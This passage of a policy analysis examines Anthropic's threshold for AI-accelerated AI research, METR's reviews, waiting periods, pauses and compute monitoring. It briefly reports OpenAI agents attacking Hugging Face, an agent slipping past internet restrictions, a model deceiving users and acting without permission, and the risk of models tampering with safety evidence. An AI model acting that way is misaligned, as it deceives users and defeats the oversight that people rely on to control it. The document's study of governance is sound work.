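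Only OpenAI's "Critical" threshold leads directly to a halt, and it requires a fivefold speed-up. A company that doubled its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, would be far below that. OpenAI would also need several months of data to confirm a fivefold speed-up, and three months at that pace would bring as much progress as 15 months at the old one.

The companies largely choose the evidence themselves. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

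### The factor of two

Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two baseline years' progress in one year. In its example, compute grows threefold in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together equal a ninefold increase in compute. A doubled rate therefore means an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

This threshold is harder to reach than it sounds if AI speeds up only the software. Suppose compute still grows threefold a year. Reaching 81 would then require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three years of progress at the old rate. A laboratory that only doubled the pace of its software research would get a 9-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency and a 27-fold gain overall, or 1.5 times the baseline pace. Anthropic similarly warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress.

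The current pace has to be double both the pace Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has kept up without such help for at least three generations of models. Without the second comparison, a company could declare a doubling just because it had a slow year beforehand. METR's separate estimate of 1.9 compares Anthropic with a single earlier period, so on its own it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met this definition.

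### One threshold through 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating all of it, which is the case that matters most in a slow takeoff.

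METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the company's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since shown Opus 4.6's limits and nobody had reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic was probably right, but its argument didn't establish the conclusion, and an argument of the same quality could easily lead to a wrong answer about a more capable model.

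In April Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research to clarify what it meant by doubling the rate of progress, and said the substance hadn't changed. The contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list a further update to the threshold. The February and August verdicts are therefore not based on identical definitions.

The August report covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic said publicly that it had not met the threshold and that the acceleration was below a factor of 2, though SiliconANGLE reports that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The private version allowed for a factor above 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that its figures imply a factor of 1.97.

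In its review of 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed what METR calls the "early warning threshold". These findings are compatible because a doubled pace of research is not itself a catastrophe. The threshold is meant to give warning while the risk is still low, and it can't do that if people treat low risk as a reason to ignore it. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, as saying that, on her reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

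Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. A company doing so has to describe its material risks to investors in a prospectus, and misleading them can bring legal liability. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. The amended prospectus also said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
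- On 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

Anthropic based its November determination on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who relied on those pages would have missed it.

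### How sure a company has to be

Suppose a company estimates its acceleration factor at 1.7, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 2.4, and its threshold is 2. If the rule is to act once the best estimate reaches 2, the company carries on as before. If the rule is to act unless the company can show that the factor is below 2, it has to act, because the interval goes up to 2.4.

On a reasonable reading of that interval, there is about a one-in-six chance that the pace has really doubled. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding whether that chance is enough to trigger action, which can't be settled by further analysis of the data. METR's estimate of 1.9, with its interval of 1.5 to 2.8, also passes under one rule and fails under the other.

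Anthropic's policy specifies neither an upper-bound rule nor a best-estimate rule. To cross the threshold, the company must "observe or expect" a doubling, but the policy doesn't state how confident it must be. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, although METR found it plausible that it had. Of the two rules, only the upper-bound rule would have required action on that evidence.

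The drawback of the upper-bound rule is that a company with poor data gets a wide interval, so it might have to act at a true acceleration of 1.2. But this also gives the company a reason to collect better data, while the best-estimate rule doesn't penalize vague measurements. Someone other than the company would need to approve the method, because otherwise the company could pick one that yields a narrow interval.

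A regulator could set more than one threshold. It could require light precautions, such as fuller logs and an outside review, as soon as nobody can rule out a doubling, and keep more burdensome ones for when a doubling is more likely than not. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties.

### Deciding what caused the doubling

Anthropic's threshold applies if it is "plausible" that a doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation rather than to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity, and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring greater acceleration. Requiring plausibility instead of proof is sensible, because METR could establish little about causes even with inside access, and a threshold that required proof might never take effect. "Substantially" is vaguer. If AI accounted for 40% of a doubling,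 the company could argue that this was substantial or that it wasn't.

The baseline is also difficult to calculate because it covers only periods without significant help from AI, and someone has to decide when that help became significant. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year, rose by 22 a year over three generations of models, and now rises by 30. If AI contributed little to the 22-point pace, that pace becomes the baseline, and 30 is an acceleration of about 1.4 times. If AI was already contributing significantly, the baseline stays at 15 and the company has reached a doubling.

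Anthropic already faces this question. In August the company was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI, but it also believed its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. The harder it is to tell when those other factors gave way to AI, the more freedom there is in choosing a baseline.

A simpler threshold would measure the pace of AI progress and ignore its cause. If the pace doubles, people have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability, whether the reason is AI or a new data centre. But one-off gains that don't feed back into research would also trigger this threshold, and a company might reasonably object to special controls on automated research when automation hadn't contributed to the speed-up.

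### Finding out too late

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, 118 days passed before it told investors. Research at twice the old pace would make as much progress in that time as it previously made in nearly eight months. The company attributes the delay to its evidence, much of which it says comes from "lagging indicators", which show a speed-up only after the research is done.

Letting Anthropic act on what it expects is the right remedy in principle, but it replaces measurements that outsiders can check with forecasts that they mostly can't. Zinner points out that the prospectus doesn't name any of the future models or give a size or date for the expected speed-up. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models.

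Outsiders could still hold the company accountable for the accuracy of its forecasts without publishing them immediately. METR could keep a dated copy, compare it with later models, and report how far off the company had been. After two or three rounds, people would have some idea of how much to trust the company's forecast of a doubling.

### A company judging itself

Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those other developers are creating anyway.

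The policy requires a full external review when a model is "highly capable" and the company has removed important information from its public report. But a model counts as highly capable only once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. So if the company wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it has no duty to let an outsider check. The Trust can request a review regardless, but it had not done so for the August report, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR looked at the section on automated research because Anthropic invited it to.

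Invited reviewers also work on the company's terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. The policy commits Anthropic to full reviews on better terms. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, the Trust must approve them, and they may publish anything that isn't confidential. At least 200 employees also see each report unredacted, which makes it harder to hide a weak argument from staff.

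According to Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, "closing the loop" is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. That gives it a motive to avoid any finding that would slow the loop down. But it also has reasons not to understate its acceleration. Investors may like to hear that a product is helping to build its successor, and securities law punishes a company that hides a known risk. Anthropic did declare the threshold met, though by November doing so had much milder consequences for the company than it would have had a year earlier.

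### The end of the commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic had crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, it would have had to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

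At the self-improvement threshold, Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research and systematic tests of Claude's alignment. It also includes what the company calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. None of these measures requires slower research, and Anthropic had launched its security projects by April, long before November.

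The industry list is much more demanding. A developer would have to make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals, and that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. It would also have to guard against its own chief executive. By this stage, AI might be doing much of the research behind the safety case, so the developer would have to consider whether its models had tampered with the evidence.

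Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses to build safeguards and the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This argument is stronger for self-improvement than for most other risks. A rival working at twice the old pace would make a year's worth of ordinary progress during a six-month pause, and might use that progress to move faster still.

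Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, holds that specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with saying openly that it would not keep its old promises. But he argues that it still broke them, that people had relied on them, and that breaking them makes future agreements between laboratories and governments harder to reach. His reply is strong because it uses Anthropic's own reasoning. If no company can safely stop alone, companies need an agreement to stop together, and such an agreement requires that others believe their promises.

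Critics also doubt that what remains can bind the company. In his companion article, Mowshowitz writes that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment", since Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time. He slightly overstates this, because the policy makes firm procedural promises about reports and reviews, but he is nearly right about the safeguards themselves. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, explains that at the self-improvement threshold Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals on its safety roadmap, and the company says those goals are not hard commitments.

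Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the company's separate compliance framework has no binding rules on internal deployment, where self-improvement happens. Dario Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms at length and listed decisions that had disadvantaged the company, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions are some evidence of good faith, but an outsider can't infer from them what the company will do next time.

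Anthropic retains one conditional promise to delay. If it has developed or is about to develop a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. To know whether the promise applies, Anthropic would need to know how capable its competitors' unreleased models are and how fast their research is moving, which companies keep secret from each other.

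## Waiting periods, pauses and other ways to slow the loop

On 30 November 2026, about three weeks after telling investors that it had met its self-improvement threshold, Anthropic adopted a rule meant to slow the feedback loop. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use it for safety and security work.

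Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also asked Congress for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", one of his five proposed principles for legislation. The legal wait would bind all frontier developers and would be much longer than Anthropic's own. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a "qualified agency" could increase it substantially, according to the proposal as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Safety work would get narrow exceptions, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

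Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, models write code to filter training data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. A regulator who wanted to forbid only the far end would have to decide how much human direction is enough, and nobody has a good measure of that. With a waiting period, the regulator needs to know only when training ended and whether the new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones.

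Companies could exploit both conditions. A developer might keep training a model for months and use unfinished versions of it for research, or divide a large gain into steps that each look too small to count. A law would have to define when training ends and which earlier model the new one is compared with.

### How much a wait slows the loop

Suppose a new model arrives every 60 days and only the newest one speeds up research. A waiting period of W days lengthens each cycle to 60 + W days, so the loop runs at 60/(60+W) of its original rate. That is about 81% for a 14-day wait, 50% for 60 days and 40% for 90.

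A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because the previous model keeps working during the wait. Suppose the new model makes research 30% faster than the previous one. In 60 days, it does work that would take the previous model 78 days. With a 14-day wait, the previous model does 14 days of that work, and the new one finishes the other 64 in 49 days. The cycle then takes 63 days instead of 60.

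| Wait | Rate if all feedback runs through the newest model | Rate if the previous model carries on | Days added to each cycle in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 81% | 95% | 3 |
| 60 days | 50% | 81% | 14 |
| 90 days | 40% | 75% | 20 |

(With a 90-day wait, each new model arrives before its predecessor's wait is over, so the company starts every cycle with a model two generations behind the newest.)

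If each new model doubled the pace of research instead, a 14-day wait would slow the loop to about 90% of its rate without a wait, and a 60-day wait would slow it to about 67%. So a wait slows the loop most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when people most need time to study the new model.

A fixed wait also has more effect as the cycles get shorter. If models arrived every 20 days, the simple formula would give 59% for a 14-day wait instead of 81%. In the fast case of the growth model, each doubling came sooner than the one before, with no lower limit on the time between them. Under a 60-day wait, a chain of models that each help to build the next could grow by at most about six models a year. Amodei has this limit in mind when he compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The wait doesn't limit the size of each improvement, though, so the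 people checking the models could still fall behind if improvements were fewer but larger.

Häggström considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that research stops during each wait. The six waits would then delay that point by 84 days. If the previous model instead continues the research during the waits, as in the table, the delay is only about 19 days.

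Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a small first step, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen it over time. He argues that even a short delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. But 14 days is a short time to study a new model. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and two outside evaluators spent three weeks just attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow time for such work. If Anthropic would have spent ten days testing a new model before giving it to researchers anyway, the rule delays its release to them by only four more days.

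### What counts as safety work

The exemption lets the company's best model work on safety, but not on capabilities, for two weeks, so safety researchers have a better tool than their colleagues during that time. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models found many of them. A wait without an exemption would have delayed that kind of work too.

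However, much safety research also makes models more capable. A tool that searches training code for sabotage also finds ordinary bugs, so fewer training runs fail. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully is alignment research, but it also produces a better research assistant. Problems that test whether a model has dangerous research skills can later serve as reinforcement learning tasks. A manager under pressure could truthfully describe each of these as safety work.

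The critical blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge it, but he announced no check on the 14 days and no log of which jobs use the new model. Anthropic could fix much of this with little effort by recording the purpose of every job run on the new model and having METR's embedded staff, who already have access to internal systems, examine a random sample. It would be harder to police what people learn, because a researcher who discovers a better training method during exempt work can't set that knowledge aside until the wait ends.

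### Other ways to slow down

Companies have also slowed parts of their work in other ways, and each leaves a different part of the loop running.

| Measure | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | Capability research with the newest model, for 14 days | Research with older models; training; releases |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research; use of existing models |
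| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
| Withheld releases at both companies | Public access to a new model | Internal use; further training |
| Redirected resources (a proposal) | The riskiest research, past a threshold | Safety research; wider use of existing AI |

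Anthropic's delay probably slows it much more than the waiting period does. It postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, while the waiting period adds three days a cycle and would take 14 cycles to add up to six weeks. UA.News reports that smaller research projects will make up part of the lost time, which would narrow the gap somewhat. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay and that it will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not good enough by January. It has also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

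People outside Anthropic did not see the original start date, as Tech Trenches points out, and they will not see the new run begin. But Tech Trenches still accepts that the company moved something, and Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble.

OpenAI paused in response to problems. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* gives two reasons for the August pause: the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It paused again in September after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

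An emergency pause starts only once somebody notices a problem, and in July OpenAI was slow to notice an attack by its agents. A waiting period applies to each new frontier model whether or not anyone has found a problem with it. But an emergency pause can stop much more, so a company could reasonably have both.

Withholding a release does the least to slow the loop. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, covers OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which deceived users more often than its predecessor and carried out tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. These decisions protect the public from a faulty or dangerous product, but a model that never reaches customers can still help build the next one. It also needs no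 chips to serve customers, which could leave more for research.

#### Redirecting research

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose that governments set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

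The growth model gives a rough estimate of the effect. With λ at 0.7, moving 30% of research effort elsewhere cuts software progress to about 78% of its usual pace, much like a 60-day wait during which the previous model stays in use. Moving half the effort cuts it to about 62%. Staff and chips would stay in use, and some could earn money, so a company might resist this less than a pause. But someone would have to decide which research is riskiest, and a rule about budgets is at least as easy to interpret loosely as one about safety work.

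Fist and colleagues say their approach will be impossible without preparation now, and they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. They judge policies by five criteria, and a waiting period meets only some of them. It meets one because it doesn't slow the spread of existing AI. But if only one company adopts it, that company is put at a disadvantage for being more cautious, which Fist and colleagues want to avoid. They also want rules to target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, while a waiting period covers every significantly better model, dangerous or not.

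### The case for pacing

In a July 2026 open letter, employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist and colleagues examined the letter's claims and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They thought it less clear how much this would speed up capabilities or how severe the risks would be. They favour preparing anyway, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

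In September, Amodei argued in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* that self-improvement was emerging across the industry and could outpace efforts to keep AI safe. His main example was the Hugging Face attack, which did little tangible damage. He warned that more capable agents behaving the same way could do far more damage, for instance by building networks of hijacked computers that are hard to remove.

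According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted companies to use the extra time to fix weaknesses in monitoring and in the sealed environments where models run, improve alignment, learn to interpret what happens inside a model, and develop tests that a clever model can't evade. He thought a slower pace was worthwhile only if they used the time this way. He also preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain capability, it could advance only if there was evidence that it had specific safety properties.

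This argument depends on safety work not speeding up as much as capabilities do. If AI made both twice as fast, slowing both would leave the gap between them unchanged. But some oversight is limited by how fast people work. An outside investigation still takes weeks of interviews, and a legislature still takes months or years to pass a law. A slower loop gives investigators and legislators more time for each generation of models, and the exemption for safety work helps with the work that AI can speed up.

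Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not do so. Zvi Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build it safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it were wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, which would show whether he opposes a pause only because of competition.

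Some members of Congress want bans rather than pacing. Ro Khanna replied to the September essay by calling for a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Read literally, Khanna's ban would cover a researcher who asks Claude to debug a training script. Lawmakers would need to separate ordinary help from full self-improvement, which a waiting period is meant to make unnecessary.

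### The cost of slowing down alone

Amodei says the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months. A company that waits 90 days while its previous model keeps working loses about three months of progress a year, which could use up its lead over American rivals. With its 14-day wait, Anthropic loses less than three weeks a year. Because the shorter wait slows progress so little, it brings little benefit and requires little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a 90-day wait if its rivals did not.

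Häggström objects to making the longer wait conditional on competitors. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally. People who agree with him call their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have replied to him. A unilateral stop might persuade governments that the danger is real, but it might also leave frontier development to the companies that worry least, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause.

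OpenAI has also paused on its own, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Tech Trenches notes that the statement has no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. It also has no waiting period, so OpenAI has endorsed the aim of pacing without committing to Anthropic's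 method.

### Rivals that do not slow

Parekh reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was among the executives who backed Amodei's September essay within hours, along with Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Google still released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposal. Hassabis may well want all the companies to slow down together without Google going first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint body for AI safety standards by early 2027.

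Meta is more openly opposed. Mark Zuckerberg replied in September that companies should police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, has since voiced concern about handing society over to AI, but he did not commit the company to anything. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also disagreed with the September plan. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on, so a slower race could reduce its sales.

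President Trump has dismissed pacing, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". He argues that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). An American waiting period would not bind Chinese laboratories. If Chinese and American developers otherwise moved at the same speed, a waiting period that delayed American developers by three months a year would erase a six-month American lead in two years and a twelve-month lead in four.

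Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes his list: blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, protecting models and research secrets from theft, and cracking down on distillation (training one model on another's output). Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly when judged by whether China would advance the frontier on its own. If Chinese developers rely partly on copying American models, slower American progress would slow them too. These arguments make a moderate wait easier to defend than a long pause, but they depend on export controls working. Scientific American notes that a wider slowdown would need companies and governments in several countries to accept the same limits at once, though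 no treaty obliges them to.

### Incumbents, regulators and lost benefits

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking "regulatory capture", in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. Tech Trenches similarly argues that, under the new plan, a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, resident evaluators and a 90-day wait far more easily than a laboratory still trying to reach the frontier.

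The objection is stronger against the tests and evaluators, which cost money, than against the wait. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and the wait would restrict only models with significantly greater capabilities. If the law compared new models with the best in the industry, a follower could catch up while the leader waited, but if it compared them with the same company's previous model, followers would have to wait too. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, replies more generally that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public.

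Other critics worry about who would enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. The power to lengthen the wait "substantially" deserves that scrutiny, because an agency that could extend 60 days to two years could impose something close to a ban without a vote in Congress. A law could limit the length of each extension, require the agency to publish its reasons and let courts review them. Leaving the decision to companies is hardly safer, and Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

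Slowing AI also delays any benefits it would bring, for example in medicine. A waiting period would delay them less than withholding a release, because a company could sell a new model to hospitals while its own researchers waited to use it. But unless the law also applied to customers, another AI developer could buy access and use the model to improve its own systems on the first day.

### Catching up after a pause

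Progress can also build up during a pause. Chip factories keep producing chips and researchers keep having ideas, and a company can use all of it at once when the pause ends. The next model might then be so much better than the last that people have little experience with anything like it. Häggström got even his 84 days only by assuming that no such backlog forms.

This matters more for longer pauses. If the compute available for training triples every year, a company that waits six weeks can start its next run with about 13% more than it would have had, and one that waits a year can start with three times as much. Short, regular waits therefore let less extra compute build up between runs than one long pause does, and they let people see each generation of models before the next arrives.

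The backlog of chips and ideas that builds up during a long pause is a reason to plan how the pause ends. A regulator could, for example, let training compute rise in steps and require tests at each step before allowing the next. The backlog is not a reason to rule out a long pause, because without the pause companies would have used those chips and ideas sooner.

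## Monitoring computing power

A regulator who lets training compute rise in steps after a pause has to know how much compute each company is using. Compute is easier to observe than anything else that goes into a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the argument that later proposals build on. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or dataset, but chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them and look up their speed, and whoever holds them can deny a user access. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. By one estimate the paper cites, only about 140 data centres drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023.

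Very few firms make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and in the early 2020s Nvidia designed over 90% of the processors (GPUs) in data centres. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan report that Nvidia's share of future computing deals with leading AI developers has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025, as those developers turn to their own chips and other suppliers. A regulator can no longer reach nearly everyone through one designer, but there are still few factories.

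### Thresholds on training compute

The best-known method is to count the operations that went into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California and New York use 10^26 in their laws on frontier models, and so did the US executive order of 2023, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025. For a sense of scale, Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of that speed take a month to perform 10^25. (The other estimates in this section also assume 40%.)

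*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on companies to report how much computing power they used, and that none had an independent technical way to check the figures. A developer could understate the computing power used in a run, or split the run across several providers so that no single record shows the total.

It could also stay under the limit honestly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to do so: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a trained model, and using more compute when running the finished model. The last needs no extra training. In the paper's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 by making many attempts at a problem or reasoning for longer.

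### How a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of this reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table applies four rates from that range to a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
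|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^22 | 7 months |

After two years, the highest rate gives a figure 400 times smaller than the lowest, so nobody can say with confidence how long a threshold will stay useful. The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different things, such as different scales of training and whether gains made after the main run are included, and partly because companies disclose little about their training compute. The 60-fold rate is hard to reconcile with the 3-fold to 10-fold rates that economists have used to model the feedback loop, but even a 3-fold rate would make a threshold outdated quickly relative to the pace of legislation.

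People disagree about whether to raise or lower the EU's threshold. Developers' training compute has doubled about every six months, so more and more models pass 10^25, and a proposal that Ansari cites would raise the threshold to 10^26. *The Closing Window* argues that a threshold has to fall if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than before. Both positions are right, because the threshold can serve different purposes. It has to rise with the frontier if it is meant to pick out the few most capable models, such as those to which a waiting period would apply, but it has to fall if it is meant to catch any model able to automate AI research and such models come to need less training compute.

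A compute threshold that falls every year soon covers small users. If it starts at 10^26 FLOP and drops tenfold a year, it reaches 10^23 after three years, and a single server with eight H100s can perform that many operations in a year. *The Closing Window* suggests that regulating compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) shows that proposals for international agreements already use limits from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP.

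The EU can update its threshold, but according to Ansari the Act contains no formula for doing so automatically. A formula would still require judgement. If the law assumed a threefold efficiency gain each year and the true rate were tenfold, the threshold would be 11 times too high after two years.

### Registers of large data centres

A register lists sites, their owners and the chips they hold. The revoked US order included a partial one, which required cloud providers to report clusters that had fast connections between chips and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. That speed requires roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the operations. A cluster of that size could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month, so the register would have shown who was able to cross the training threshold.

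That duty ended with the order. Narrower reporting began in November 2026 under a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the recipient, model, number and computing power of the chips each month. These reports cover only new shipments to the five countries, so they leave out the chips that American laboratories use at home. Sastry and colleagues discuss a much broader idea, an international register of AI chips.

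Owners could evade a register of computing clusters by keeping a cluster just below the reporting size or by not declaring it. A very large cluster is hard to hide because it needs so much power and gives off so much heat, which infrared imaging can detect from a distance. A more basic weakness is that a register records computing capacity but not how it is used. One company may use its cluster to answer customers' questions, while another uses an identical cluster to run experiments on its next model.

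### Customer checks by cloud providers

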